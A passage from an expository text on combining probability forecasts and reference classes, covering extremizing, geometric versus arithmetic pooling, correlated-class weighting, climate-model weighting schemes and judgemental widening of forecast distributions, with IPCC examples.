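combined odds = O_a × (G/O_a)^d

When d = 1, this is the ordinary geometric mean, and the starting point makes no difference. When d equals the number of forecasts and the starting point is the base rate, it is Pollock's rule. Values of d in between treat the forecasts as partly independent evidence.

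Extremizing can raise or lower the combined forecast, depending on the starting point. For three forecasts of 30% and d = 1.5, extremizing from a base rate of 10% gives 46%, while extremizing from 50% gives 22%. Many forecasters use 50% by default, which is risky for rare events.

*Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (Satopää et al., 2014) tested several methods on the forecasts of about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The extremized geometric mean of odds was the most accurate. However, the best value of the extremizing factor d could have been anywhere from about 1.2 to 3.9, and the paper estimated it from questions whose answers were already known. A forecaster who can choose d after seeing the answers can always find a value that would have improved the forecasts, unless they were already perfectly calibrated.

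### How overlapping information limits extremizing

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, gave extremizing a firmer basis with a model in which each forecaster sees part of the relevant information, and the parts may overlap. They showed that the right amount of extremizing depends on this overlap. If everyone has seen the same information, the average already reflects all of it and needs no extremizing. If each person has seen different information, each forecast reflects only part of the total, so the average stays too close to the base rate.

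A simplified model shows how much this matters. Suppose each class provides a noisy reading that tends to be higher if the event will happen. The readings are equally accurate, their errors follow a normal curve, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The best combination then adds up the logarithms of the k likelihood ratios and divides the sum by 1 + (k − 1)ρ. In the extremizing formula, this makes d equal to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), which is the effective number of classes. For three classes at 30% and a base rate of 10%, the results are:

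| Correlation between the errors | Effective number of classes (d) | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 86% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 46% |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 35% |
| 1 | 1 | 30% |

Even a modest correlation removes much of the gain. At ρ = 0.25, the probability that the event won't happen is 38% instead of 14%.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, studied how to combine experts' forecasts when nobody knows how much their information overlaps. They imagined an adversary who decides what each expert knows in order to make the method perform as badly as possible, subject to the condition that an additional expert's information adds less when the group already knows more. Among methods that push the simple average away from the experts' common starting point, they found that the one with the best worst-case performance multiplies the distance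 from that point by 1.29 for two experts and 1.41 for three. The factor never rises above about 1.73, however many experts there are.

Applied directly to probabilities, this combines three forecasts of 30% into one of 38% when the base rate is 10%. It guards against the worst case rather than estimating the overlap. With 100 experts, it guarantees only about 2.6% of the improvement from pooling all their information, compared with 1.9% for the simple average.

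The condition of diminishing returns can also fail. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl each get one of three cards numbered 1 to 3, and the highest card wins. Ann sees that she has the 1 and gives Carl a 50% chance. Ben sees that he has the 2 and also gives Carl a 50% chance. Together they know that Carl has the 3 and will certainly win. With a base rate of one third, even Pollock's rule gives him only 67%. No formula that uses only the forecasts can be right in general, because the right answer also depends on how the pieces of information fit together.

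### The debate over which mean to use

Writers on forecasting forums disagree about whether the arithmetic mean of probabilities or the geometric mean of odds is the better default. One argument for the geometric mean is that it uses more of the information in extreme forecasts. If one expert gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%, the arithmetic mean is 5.05%. If the second expert lowers their forecast to 0.01%, the arithmetic mean hardly changes, while the geometric mean falls from 1.0% to 0.3%.

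*Average probabilities, not log odds* replies that an extreme forecast need not reflect better evidence. Someone who knows nothing about a coin will give a chance of about one in a million that 20 flips produce a particular sequence, whereas someone who gives 10% must think they know something remarkable. And because log odds have no limit, one unreliable source can move their average by any amount. A commenter on the post described ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say 1 in 100 million and one says 1 in 10, so the arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which is far too high. Another commenter answered that in other cases the tenth person may be the only one who has looked up the answer, and the forecasts alone don't show which situation it is.

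Another argument for the geometric mean is that, if everyone agrees on the likelihood ratio of new evidence, updating each forecast and then taking the geometric mean gives the same result as taking the mean first and then updating it. The linear pool lacks this property if its weights stay fixed. Its defenders answer that the weights should change, because the new evidence also shows which expert to trust. *Support for Geometric Pooling* describes another limitation of the linear pool. When experts share a prior, a linear pool with positive weights on all of them can't match what an observer would get by treating their opinions as evidence and applying Bayes' rule, except in trivial cases.

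For forecasts of dates, the most serious objection to the geometric mean of odds is that its probabilities don't always add up to 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three experts and three outcomes whose combined probabilities total only 97.5%. The gap is larger in the running example, where the method gives 43% for the first 30 years, 42% for years 30 to 50, and 6% for any later date, a total of 91%. A forecaster can scale the figures up to 100%, but the chance for the first 30 years then depends on how the later years are divided. Combining only the cumulative chances for each year avoids this inconsistency, although the chance for years 30 to 50 is then 51% instead of 42%. The linear pool gives the same probabilities whether it combines the chances for each period or the cumulative chances.

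Tests on real forecasts favour the geometric mean. On 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with more weight on recent forecasts, the geometric mean had a log loss of 0.370 and the arithmetic mean 0.392. (Lower is better, and log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily.) Extremizing the geometric mean away from 50% by Neyman and Roughgarden's factor lowered its loss to 0.351, and extremizing away from 36% lowered it to 0.340. But 36% was the share of these same questions that resolved "yes", which nobody could have known when forecasting. Metaculus forecasts were also underconfident before 2020, so almost any method that made them more extreme would have helped.

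A simulation by another reader of the post suggests a further reason for the geometric mean's success. Each simulated expert watched the same evidence accumulate but stopped at a random time. The experts who watched longest tended to give more extreme forecasts, and averaging log odds gave those forecasts more influence. Extremizing would make no sense here, because the best-informed expert already knows everything the others know.

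These results don't transfer easily to reference classes. A class's success rate may be very low only because the class is small or unsuitable, so a low rate doesn't show that the class contains more information than the others. The arithmetic mean is still right for rival answers. The geometric mean is better for combining forecasts from people who have each weighed most of the evidence, and Epoch AI made a similar distinction between its methods when it combined published AI timelines. Multiplying is justified only when the classes capture different features of the case and the forecaster knows the base rate, and few forecasts of a new technology meet both conditions.

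## Calculating a correction for correlated classes

Correlated reference classes cause two separate problems. Counting the same evidence twice puts the centre of the distribution in the wrong place, and overlooking an error the classes share makes the distribution too narrow. Reweighting the classes can correct the centre, but it doesn't make the distribution wide enough to account for the shared error.

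Suppose someone adds a fifth class to the running example without noticing that it has the same members as the class centred on 20 years. With equal weights, the average falls from 32 to 29.6 years. Giving each copy half the weight of each other class brings the average back to 32. This correction also narrows the distribution slightly, reducing the linear pool's standard deviation from 15.2 to 15.0 years.

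The shared-error model shows why weights can't do more. If the weights add up to 1, the combined centre is

w₁m₁ + … + wₖmₖ = μ + s + (w₁u₁ + … + wₖuₖ)

The weights affect only the classes' own errors. The shared error s is the same whatever the weights are.

### An example with overlapping classes

Jacob Steinhardt, who was teaching a course on forecasting, wanted to estimate the chance that the book *Will* would be among Amazon's three best-selling nonfiction books in the week of 21 November. It had been first the week before, and seventh the week before that. He copied out six weeks of rankings and found four reference classes:

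| Class of books | In the top 3 a week later | Assumed bias | Share after removing the bias | Variance of the error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in the top 3 | 5 of 15 | −0.1 | 0.43 | 0.026 | 51% |
| first | 1 of 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.050 | 26% |
| in the top 3, and in the top 8 a week earlier | 1 of 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.073 | 18% |
| first, and in the top 8 a week earlier | 1 of 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.255 | 5% |

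The class of 15 contains the other three, and the class of two lies inside all the others. The single success in each of the three smaller classes must therefore be the same book in the same week. Their shares of 20%, 25% and 50% come from dividing that one success by three different totals, so they are not three separate findings.

Steinhardt first made a quick estimate by scoring each class out of 10 for its amount of data and similarity to *Will*. He used the scores as weights and got 0.30. (He lists the scores as 6, 3.5, 3 and 2, but his formula uses 6, 4, 3.5 and 2. The listed scores would give 0.31.) He thought 0.30 was too low, because books in the top three stayed there a third of the time, and a book in first place should do at least as well as a typical book in the top three.

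Steinhardt's more careful method treats each class as a noisy estimate of the probability for *Will*. A class's true rate may differ from that probability by a bias, which the method treats as known, and by an unknown amount with standard deviation σᵢ. Steinhardt guessed the bias and σᵢ for each class. For the top-three class, he assumed a bias of −0.1 and a σᵢ of 0.1. The observed share p also differs from the true rate because the class has only N members, which adds a variance of about p(1 − p)/(N − 1). For the top-three class, the total variance is 0.01 + 0.016 = 0.026. He subtracted the biases, weighted each class by 1 divided by its total variance, and got a probability of 0.34.

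Inverse-variance weights are right only if the errors are independent. Steinhardt pointed out that these errors aren't independent, because the first-place books also belong to the top-three class. He reduced the weight of the first-place class by intuition, which raised the estimate to 0.36. He didn't give the new weight, but a cut of about 40% would produce that figure.

The covariances from shared members provide a check on his intuition. If every book has a variance of 2/9, which follows from the 5 successes in 15, and Steinhardt's assumptions about bias and σᵢ still hold, the weights that minimise the error are 71%, 18%, 15% and −4%. The estimate is again 0.36, compared with 0.35 if the same inputs are used but the overlap is ignored. The overlap has a much larger effect on the standard deviation, which is 0.15 even with the best weights. A forecaster who ignored the overlap would calculate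 0.11.

Neither correction mattered much. Another member of the course staff noticed that autobiographies often stay in the top three and that *Will* had been better received than most autobiographies, gave a probability well above 50%, and turned out to be right. We can't tell from one outcome whose probability was better calibrated, but the new reference class changed the forecast far more than better weights did. Steinhardt concluded that it is usually better to choose weights by intuition and spend the time looking at the problem from other angles.

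### The general rule for weights

For two unbiased estimates with error variances σ₁² and σ₂² and covariance σ₁₂, *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) gives the weight on the first estimate that minimises the mean squared error:

(σ₂² − σ₁₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂)

This formula gives the weights when one reference class lies inside another. In the earlier example of 15 machines, five of them from one laboratory, the average of all 15 has an error variance of 9.6, the laboratory's average has an error variance of 28.8, and their covariance is 9.6. The weight on the larger class is (28.8 − 9.6)/(9.6 + 28.8 − 19.2) = 1, so the laboratory's average gets zero weight. Any subset that differs from the whole class only by sampling noise also gets zero weight, because its covariance with the larger class equals the larger class's variance.

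Now suppose the new machine comes from that laboratory, and the laboratory's typical wait differs from other laboratories' by an unknown amount with a standard deviation of 6 years. The record of all 15 machines is then less reliable, with an error variance of 25.6, and the optimal weight on the laboratory's own record rises from zero to 45%. So whether to use a narrow class as well as a broad one depends on how much the forecaster expects the narrow class to differ from the rest of the broad one.

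With more than two classes, the calculation needs a matrix, Σ, which has the error variances of the class centres on its diagonal and their covariances everywhere else. The best weights are

w = Σ⁻¹1/(1ᵀΣ⁻¹1)

Here Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the matrix and 1 is a column of ones. Each class's weight is therefore proportional to the sum of its row in the inverse matrix, and the denominator makes the weights add up to 1. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, traces the method to a 1969 article by John Bates and Clive Granger, which dealt only with pairs of forecasts. Paul Newbold and Granger extended it to more than two forecasts in 1974.

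If the errors are uncorrelated, the rule reduces to inverse-variance weights. If all the variances are equal and all the correlations are equal, it gives equal weights. The running example has equal variances and equal correlations, so its best weights are 25% each whether ρ is 0 or 0.8. But the higher correlation makes the forecast much wider, because the error variance of the average rises from 27 at ρ = 0 to 453 at ρ = 0.8.

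When all classes are equally precise, correlation changes the weights only if some classes are more correlated than others. If four equally precise classes have an error correlation of 0.5 with one another and a fifth, just as precise, has an independent error, the fifth should get 38% of the weight and the others 15% each. The five classes are then as informative as about 2.6 independent ones, compared with 2.3 under equal weights.

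### Why equal weights often do as well

The general rule requires knowing Σ, which contains four variances and six covariances for four classes, and 210 such numbers for twenty. Economists estimate these numbers from past forecast errors, and Clemen and Winkler (1986) pointed out that the weights depend on that estimate.

When correlations are high, a small mistake in one correlation can change the weights a great deal. Suppose one class gives an estimate of 28 years with an error standard deviation of 8 years, and another gives 36 years with an error standard deviation of 12.

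| Error correlation | Weight on the class at 28 years | Weight on the class at 36 years | Combined centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 80% | 20% | 29.6 years |
| 0.6 | 93% | 7% | 28.6 years |
| 0.8 | 124% | −24% | 26.1 years |

At a correlation of 0.8, the combined centre is earlier than the centre of either class. The less reliable class's errors tend to be larger and in the same direction as the other's, so if its centre is later, both are probably too late. But this reasoning requires a precise value for the correlation, and a forecaster with a short record can't distinguish 0.6 from 0.8. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* restricts the weight to between 0 and 1, which here would mean ignoring the class at 36 years.

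Weights based on estimated correlations have a poor record. Clemen reports that they performed badly in Newbold and Granger's comparison. He also reports that Robert Winkler and Spyros Makridakis confirmed in 1983 that it is usually better to ignore correlations when calculating weights. Simple averages also often beat more sophisticated methods, a finding James Stock and Mark Watson named the forecast combination puzzle.

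The usual explanation is estimation error. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes work by Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis showing that estimated weights can be further from the true optimum than equal weights are. It also cites Graham Elliott's finding that the largest possible gain from optimal weights is often small enough for estimation error to cancel it. The question isn't fully settled. According to Wang and colleagues, Zischke and others argued in 2022 that, with a large sample, the variation in a combined forecast's performance comes from estimating the individual forecasting models, not the weights.

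Better weights can improve forecasts of dates even less, because they don't reduce the scatter of outcomes within a class. In the example with classes at 28 and 36 years, if the correlation is known to be exactly 0.4 and the within-class variance is 144, optimal weights lower the total standard deviation from 14.7 years to 14.2.

A compromise is to start with a prior estimate of Σ and update it gradually as data accumulate. In the version that Wang and colleagues attribute to Clemen and Winkler, the inverse of Σ is an average of a prior inverse and one estimated from past errors, and the number of past observations, T, determines how much the data count. Someone forecasting the date of a new technology with untested reference classes has T = 0, so the weights depend entirely on the prior. If the prior treats all classes alike, the weights are equal.

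So equal weights are a sensible starting point, but it still makes sense to remove obvious duplicates. Wang and colleagues describe a procedure by Lichtendahl and Winkler that removes forecasting models that do worse than a simple benchmark, then excludes pairs of models with highly correlated errors. A forecaster can similarly merge reference classes that share most of their members, without estimating any correlations.

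### How climate scientists weight similar models

Climate scientists have a version of this problem because research groups borrow ideas and computer code from one another. Traditionally each model got one vote, so a model that existed in several slightly different versions counted several times. Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, proposed the following weight for model i, which they then scale so that all the weights add up to 1:

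wᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ²/σ_D²) / (1 + the sum of exp(−Sᵢⱼ²/σ_S²) over all other models j)

Dᵢ is the distance between model i's output and observations, and Sᵢⱼ is the distance between the outputs of models i and j. The numerator gives less weight to models that match the observations poorly. The denominator is the effective number of copies of the model. It is close to 1 if no other model is similar. If there is one exact copy, the denominator is 2, so each of the two models gets half the weight it would get alone. If the only similar model is at a distance of σ_S, the denominator is about 1.37. The constant σ_D sets how strongly a poor match to observations reduces a model's weight, and σ_S sets how close two models must be to count as similar.

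Suppose the reference classes fall into separate groups, all variances are equal, and every pair within a group has error correlation ρ. The general rule then divides the weight of each class in a group of n by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Knutti's denominator is the same if the similarity score for each pair equals ρ.

A forecaster can therefore use the scheme by judging the similarity scores and replacing the match to observations with relevance. If the classes centred on 20 and 28 years share most of their data, they might get a similarity score of 0.8. Each class then gets 1/1.8 = 0.56 of a full weight. The weights again correct the linear pool's centre, moving its mean from 32 to 34.3 years, but they don't widen the pool, whose standard deviation falls from 15.0 to 14.8.

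The similarity score should describe shared members, data and assumptions, not how close the centres are, because a forecaster who treated every agreement as duplication would discard real confirmation. Knutti and colleagues recognised a related danger in their own scheme, where two independent models that both approach reality become more alike and may lose weight as a result. They thought this mattered little in their case, because most models were much further from the observations than duplicates were from each other. A forecaster can't assume the same of reference classes for a new technology.

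Knutti and colleagues tested the scheme on September Arctic sea ice. Some models had almost no ice even today, while others had more ice in 2100 than satellites now observe. They judged each model by its average ice extent, the recent trend in that extent, and the average and variability of its surface temperatures. Under a moderate emissions scenario, the weighted models projected nearly ice-free Septembers by 2100, with a very likely range of zero to about 4 million square kilometres. The unweighted range was too wide to support a conclusion. Most of the narrowing probably came from the comparison with observations, because the results depended only weakly on σ_S.

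To check whether the narrower range was justified, the group treated each model in turn as the real climate and used the others to predict it. The predicted 90% range should contain the treated-as-real climate about 90% of the time, which required a σ_D of at least 0.37. When they repeated the test with only one model per institution, the minimum rose to 0.57, and the ranges for the future would be about 20% wider. The first test had probably made the predictions look too good because it included models closely related to the one being predicted.

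The same test works on reference classes. If we treat each class in the running example as the truth in turn, the 80% interval from pooling the other three contains about 72% of its outcomes, which suggests the pool is somewhat too narrow. But the test can't detect an error that all the classes share, because the class treated as the truth has the same error. Knutti and colleagues similarly warn that common structural biases limit what one can infer from their test.

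### Restoring the missing width

In *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, Winkler gave the variance that goes with the optimal weights. Mitchell (2013), in *The Recalibrated and Copula Opinion Pools*, restates it as

variance of the combined centre = 1/(1ᵀΣ⁻¹1)

If the forecasters' errors are independent, this variance tends to zero as the number of forecasters grows, but a shared error leaves a variance of ρτ² however many forecasters there are. Mitchell's further claim that the variance tends to zero so long as all the covariances are zero or positive therefore does not hold for shared errors.

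For reference classes, Σ has to contain the errors in the class centres, not the scatter of outcomes within each class. That scatter doesn't average out as classes are added, so the forecaster has to add it back after combining the centres. If a forecaster instead put the within-class variance of 144 on the diagonal and assumed independence, the combined variance would be 144/4 = 36, giving a standard deviation of 6 years, half that of any single class.

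The shared-error model adds it back, but requires a value for ρ. A forecaster who doesn't know the value can spread probability over several. In the running example, ρ values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 give total variances of 197, 277 and 597. All three distributions are centred on 32 years, so if the three values are equally likely, the overall variance is the average, 357, and the standard deviation is 18.9 years. The 80% interval runs from about year 9 to year 55.

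Using the average correlation of 0.5 would have given a standard deviation of only 16.7 years. Uncertainty about ρ widens the distribution because the variance rises increasingly fast as ρ approaches 1. The possibility that ρ is 0.8 accounts for 71% of the average error variance, so the result depends heavily on how likely the forecaster thinks high correlations are. If the probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 are 50%, 40% and 10%, the standard deviation is 16.4 years. If 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 are equally likely, it is 23.1 years. A uniform prior on ρ between 0 and 1 gives an infinite variance, although the percentiles of the distribution are still finite.

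These figures also assume that the variance of each class's own error is known. With a vague prior on that variance, the average error variance again triples and the standard deviation rises to 28 years, mostly because of unlikely, extreme values.

A prior on ρ, like a fixed ρ, barely widens the distribution when the classes agree closely. The table compares a prior that gives ρ equal chances of being 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 with one that gives the standard deviation of the shared error equal chances of being 5, 10 or 20 years.

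| Method | Standard deviation with centres 20, 28, 36, 44 | Standard deviation with centres 30, 31, 33, 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 15.0 years | 12.1 years |
| Prior on ρ | 18.9 years | 12.3 years |
| Prior on the shared error in years | 18.6 years | 17.9 years |

The two priors give nearly the same answer when the centres are widely scattered, but only the prior in years adds much width when the centres agree. The prior in years is therefore the better choice unless the forecaster has good evidence that shared errors are small whenever own errors are small.

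### Pools with an adjustable width

Instead of modelling the shared error, a forecaster can add a setting to the linear pool and adjust it until past forecasts have the right width. Gneiting and Ranjan analysed two methods of this kind. The spread-adjusted linear pool stretches or shrinks each distribution around its own median by a factor c before averaging:

G(t) = w₁F₁(m₁ + (t − m₁)/c) + … + wₖFₖ(mₖ + (t − mₖ)/c)

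Here mᵢ is the median of class i, which equals its centre in the running example. If c is 1, this is the ordinary linear pool. Stretching multiplies the within-class variance by c² and doesn't change the between-class variance, so the total variance in the running example is 144c² + 80. A c of 1.39 matches the variance of 357 from the prior on ρ.

The beta-transformed linear pool first averages the probabilities and then changes the result:

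G(t) = B(F(t))

F is the linear pool, and B is the cumulative curve of a beta distribution with parameters α and β. If both are 1, the pool is unchanged. If they are equal and above 1, probabilities move towards 0 and 1, which narrows the distribution. If they are equal and below 1, the distribution widens. Unequal values also shift it earlier or later.

| Method | Chance by year 10 | Chance by year 30 | Chance by year 50 |
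|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 7% | 45% | 88% |
| Prior on ρ of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 | 11% | 45% | 84% |
| Spread-adjusted pool, c = 1.39 | 12% | 46% | 83% |
| Beta-transformed pool, α = β = 0.5 | 17% | 47% | 78% |

Gneiting and Ranjan proved that the beta-transformed pool can always reach the right width by their measure if the distributions are continuous and cover the same range of outcomes. They also showed that the spread-adjusted pool sometimes can't, using a set of forecasts that all lie far to one side of the truth, which is what a large shared error produces. The spread-adjusted pool fails in this case because it stretches each curve around its own median, which leaves all the medians in the wrong place.

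If the event may never happen, the beta transformation can unintentionally change the probability of "never". For example, if the linear pool levels off at 80%, setting α = β = 0.5 lowers that to 70%, which raises the chance of "never" from 20% to 30%. To avoid this, one can transform only the distribution of dates assuming the event happens, and set the chance of "never" separately.

Leaving out some classes is a simpler way to change the width. Wang and colleagues describe the trimmed pool, in which forecasters drop the distributions with the most extreme means to narrow the result, or those with the most moderate means to widen it. In the running example, dropping the classes at 28 and 36 years raises the standard deviation from 15.0 to 17.0 years. That is close to the 16.7 years for ρ = 0.5, but only by coincidence, and there is no evidence against the two dropped classes.

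Gneiting and Ranjan choose c, or α and β, by maximising the average logarithm of the probability density that the combined forecasts gave to the actual outcomes. In one simulation, they fitted these parameters to 500 forecasts with known outcomes and tested the result on 500 more. The three forecasters each knew part of the truth and were well calibrated, so the linear pool was too wide, and the best c was 0.78. In earlier work on weather forecasts, estimates of c ranged from 0.65 to 1.03. Such values would be wrong for reference classes, because their scatter doesn't already allow for the error in the class centre, so a factor of 0.78 would narrow a distribution that probably needs widening.

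Mitchell's method also uses past outcomes, but it estimates how the errors move together. It does this with a copula, a function that describes the dependence between several quantities separately from the distribution of each one. The dependence can vary across the distribution. In an application to UK inflation, two forecasts were more closely related when inflation was near the middle of the distribution than when it was extreme. Mitchell found that the copula pool could be more accurate than the linear pool in many realistic situations. Unlike inflation forecasters, who get a new outcome to learn from every quarter, someone forecasting the date of a one-off event gets none in time to use it.

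Even a modest collection of past cases would leave the correction very uncertain. In Gneiting and Ranjan's simulation, the standard error of c was 0.03 with 500 cases. Standard errors shrink roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so 20 cases would give a standard error of about 0.15. An estimate of 1.0 would then be compatible with values from 0.7 to 1.3, a range that includes pools that are much too wide and pools that are much too narrow.

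A forecaster could try to build such a collection from older technologies by working out the forecasts that similar reference classes would have given at the time and comparing them with the actual arrival dates. The collection would have to include technologies that never arrived, and the forecaster would have to choose the classes without hindsight. The older technologies would also be a reference class, so if the new technology differs from all of them in the same way, the estimated correction will be wrong.

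## Widening the distribution by judgement

The corrections so far require either a value for the error correlation ρ or a set of past forecasts with known outcomes. Someone forecasting the arrival of a new kind of machine usually has neither. They may still know what could make all their reference classes wrong together, and by roughly how many years. For example, an engineer can often say whether simulation software is more likely to save two years or fifteen, even though few people can say whether ρ is 0.5 or 0.7.

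### Estimating the shared error in years

The forecaster first lists everything that could make the estimates from all the classes too early, or all of them too late. The usual candidates are a database, a way of selecting cases or a difference from the new case that all the classes share, and the forecaster's own assumptions. For AGI, the forecaster can find more candidates in lists of common mistakes. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, describes 14 mistakes, including the assumption that AI research is just "hill-climbing", or steady improvement in small steps.

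For each item, the forecaster then judges how far it would move the centre, and in which direction. An 80% range is a convenient way to write this down. For a normal curve, its middle is the best estimate, and half its width divided by 1.28 is the standard deviation. Here are some invented judgements for the running example:

| What could make all four classes wrong | 80% range for the correction | Best estimate | Variance |
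|---|---|---|---|
| The database dates projects from their announcement | 0.5 to 5.5 years later | 3 years later | 4 |
| All the past machines predate simulation software | 0 to 16 years earlier | 8 years earlier | 39 |
| One person chose all the classes | 10 years earlier to 10 years later | no change | 61 |

Together, the best estimates lower the centre by 5 years, from 32 to 27. The variances add up to 104, so the remaining shared error has a standard deviation of about 10 years. Adding the within-class variance of 144 and the variance of 27 for the average of the classes' own errors gives a total variance of 275, or a standard deviation of 16.6 years.

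This puts the chance of the event by year 10 at 15%, compared with 7% in the linear pool. Widening the distribution without shifting it would have given 9%, so a forecaster who accounts for shared errors only by widening the intervals would miss most of the increase.

If the weights are probabilities that each class is the right one, the 104 should instead be added to the linear pool's variance of 224, which gives a standard deviation of 18.1 years. In either case, changing the weights can't replace this added variance. Steinhardt's intuitive cut to the weight of an overlapping class, for example, corrected only for double counting.

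Adding the variances assumes that the items are unrelated. If two of them describe the same worry in different words, the forecaster should count it once. The ranges are also likely to be too narrow, given how often the truth falls outside people's intervals. If these "80%" ranges contain the right correction only half the time, the shared error has a variance of about 374 instead of 104, and the total standard deviation is about 23 years. The forecaster can check each range by asking whether a value outside it would be surprising.

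### Three ways to widen

The calculation above widens the distribution by adding variance. This suits errors that are a certain number of years whatever the length of the wait, such as a database that starts the clock three years late. The trouble is that a wide normal curve extends into the past:

| Standard deviation around year 32 | Chance by year 10 | Part of that on past dates | Chance by year 10 after removing past dates |
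|---|---|---|---|
| 15.0 years | 7% | 1.6% | 5.5% |
| 16.7 years | 9% | 2.7% | 6.8% |
| 24.4 years | 18% | 9.5% | 9.8% |

We know that the event hasn't happened yet, so we can remove the probability on past dates and scale the rest up to 100%. With the widest curve, this nearly halves the chance that the event happens by year 10. It also moves the mean from 32 years to almost 37, although the forecaster didn't intend a later forecast. Adding variance to a normal curve is therefore a poor way to produce a wide distribution.

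Another option is to stretch the distribution on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios. If M is the median and c is the stretching factor, each date t moves to

M × (t/M)^c

If a forecast has a median of 30 years and an 80% interval of 15 to 60 years, each end is a factor of 2 from the median. With c = 1.25, the factor becomes 2^1.25 = 2.38, and the interval runs from 13 to 71 years. If the distribution is a normal curve on the logarithmic scale, the chance of the event within ten years rises from 2% to 5%. No probability falls in the past, and the late end moves much further than the early end.

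This method suits errors that multiply the wait, as when everything takes 1.5 times as long as it used to. The forecaster can calculate c from the size of such an error, because variances add on the logarithmic scale too. A c of 1.25 multiplies the variance by 1.56, as would an independent error that typically multiplied or divided the wait by 1.5. If a factor of 2 seems more realistic, c is 1.63 and the interval runs from about 10 to 93 years.

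Proportional stretching adds little width to forecasts of short waits. With c = 1.25, a forecast with a median of 4 years and an interval of 2 to 8 years widens to 1.7 to 9.5 years, which hardly allows for a database that is off by three years.

A forecaster can also mix in a broad distribution, which amounts to adding one more class to the linear pool for the possibility that none of the others has much to do with the case. The weight on it is the probability of that. Suppose the broad distribution has the same median of 30 years but an 80% interval of 3 to 300 years, and gets 20% of the weight:

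| Forecast with a median of 30 years | 80% interval | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 10 years | Chance of more than 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 to 60 | 0.05% | 2% | 1% |
| Stretched, c = 1.25 | 13 to 71 | 0.4% | 5% | 4% |
| 20% broad distribution | 12 to 74 | 3% | 7% | 6% |

The last two forecasts have almost the same 80% interval, but the mixture gives the event eight times the chance of happening within five years, a difference that readers would miss if they saw only the intervals. Mixing is the natural choice when the forecaster worries that the classes are irrelevant, and stretching is the natural choice when they seem relevant but may all be off by some factor.

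A mixture of forecasts can have more than one peak. CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, recommends combining forecasts with mixture models. In its example, historical cases suggest 3 to 4 years between major breakthroughs, a trend in computing power suggests 1.5 to 2 years, and the combined forecast is 2 to 3 years, with wider intervals. But a mixture would put very little probability between 2 and 3 years, because neither forecast does. The chapter's combined forecast is closer to an average of the dates, with some width added by judgement.

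### The IPCC's "likely" ranges

Climate scientists have widened a range by judgement in a case where the evidence was much better. In the Fifth Assessment Report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, the *Summary for Policymakers* (2013) defines "very likely" as a probability of 90–100% and "likely" as 66–100%. *Long-term Climate Change*, a chapter of the same report, rates the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of a group of climate models as only "likely", although that range contains 90% of the models' distribution. Under the scenario with the highest emissions, for example, the scientists judged that the world would likely be 2.6 to 4.8 °C warmer in 2081–2100 than in 1986–2005.

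They gave several reasons. Nobody had designed the group of models to explore the full range of uncertainty, so its spread did not directly measure uncertainty about the real climate. The models' range also didn't fully cover the uncertainty about how strongly greenhouse gases and other factors will change the Earth's energy balance. The scientists thought this uncertainty was small, and allowed for it "by treating the 5 to 95% as a likely rather than very likely range".

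The best reason came from outside the models' temperature projections. Warming this century depends mostly on the transient climate response, a measure of how much the planet warms while carbon dioxide is still rising. The IPCC had used several lines of evidence to assess a likely range for this response, and that range was similar to the models' 5–95% range for it. If the models' 5–95% range for the transient climate response is only a likely range, their 5–95% range for warming should be treated as one too. The scientists applied this argument only to global mean temperature, with high confidence for the end of the century but only medium confidence for mid-century, when other uncertainties matter more.

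For sea level, the IPCC also lowered the confidence level of the model ranges from 90% to "likely". Its stated reason, in a report table that GreenFacts reproduces, was "additional uncertainties or different levels of confidence in models".

The amount of widening can be estimated by assuming a normal distribution, in which the middle 90% extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the centre and the middle 66% extends 0.954. If the range of 2.6 to 4.8 °C has a probability of exactly 66%, the standard deviation is 1.72 times what the models' spread implies, and a true 90% range would be about 1.8 to 5.6 °C. In the shared-error model, with many equally precise climate models, this would correspond to a ρ of about 0.75. These are upper limits, because "likely" means at least 66%. The factor of 1.72 is also an interpretation and not an IPCC calculation, since the IPCC described its ranges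 as an expert assessment and "not probabilistic".

The IPCC also shifted its range. For 2016–2035, where it could estimate the size of the error, it projected temperatures somewhat cooler than the models' 5–95% range. It did not extend this correction to 2046–2065 because it could not quantify how the same factors would affect later decades.

The IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report used a proportional method, with a likely range from 40% below the models' average warming to 60% above it. The Fifth Assessment Report noted that a constant percentage understates the uncertainty in scenarios where the climate stabilises, because natural variability then makes up more of the total. Logarithmic stretching likewise understates the uncertainty for short waits.

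The IPCC relied less on relabelling in its Sixth Assessment. According to the *AR6 WGI Report* (2021), this was the first time it had built its temperature ranges by explicitly combining model projections with observed warming and updated estimates of climate sensitivity. According to a figure caption, it averaged the ranges from models constrained by observations with those from an emulator, a simpler model set to match the updated sensitivity estimates. This is closer to quantile averaging than to a linear pool, because disagreement between the two sets of ranges doesn't widen the result.

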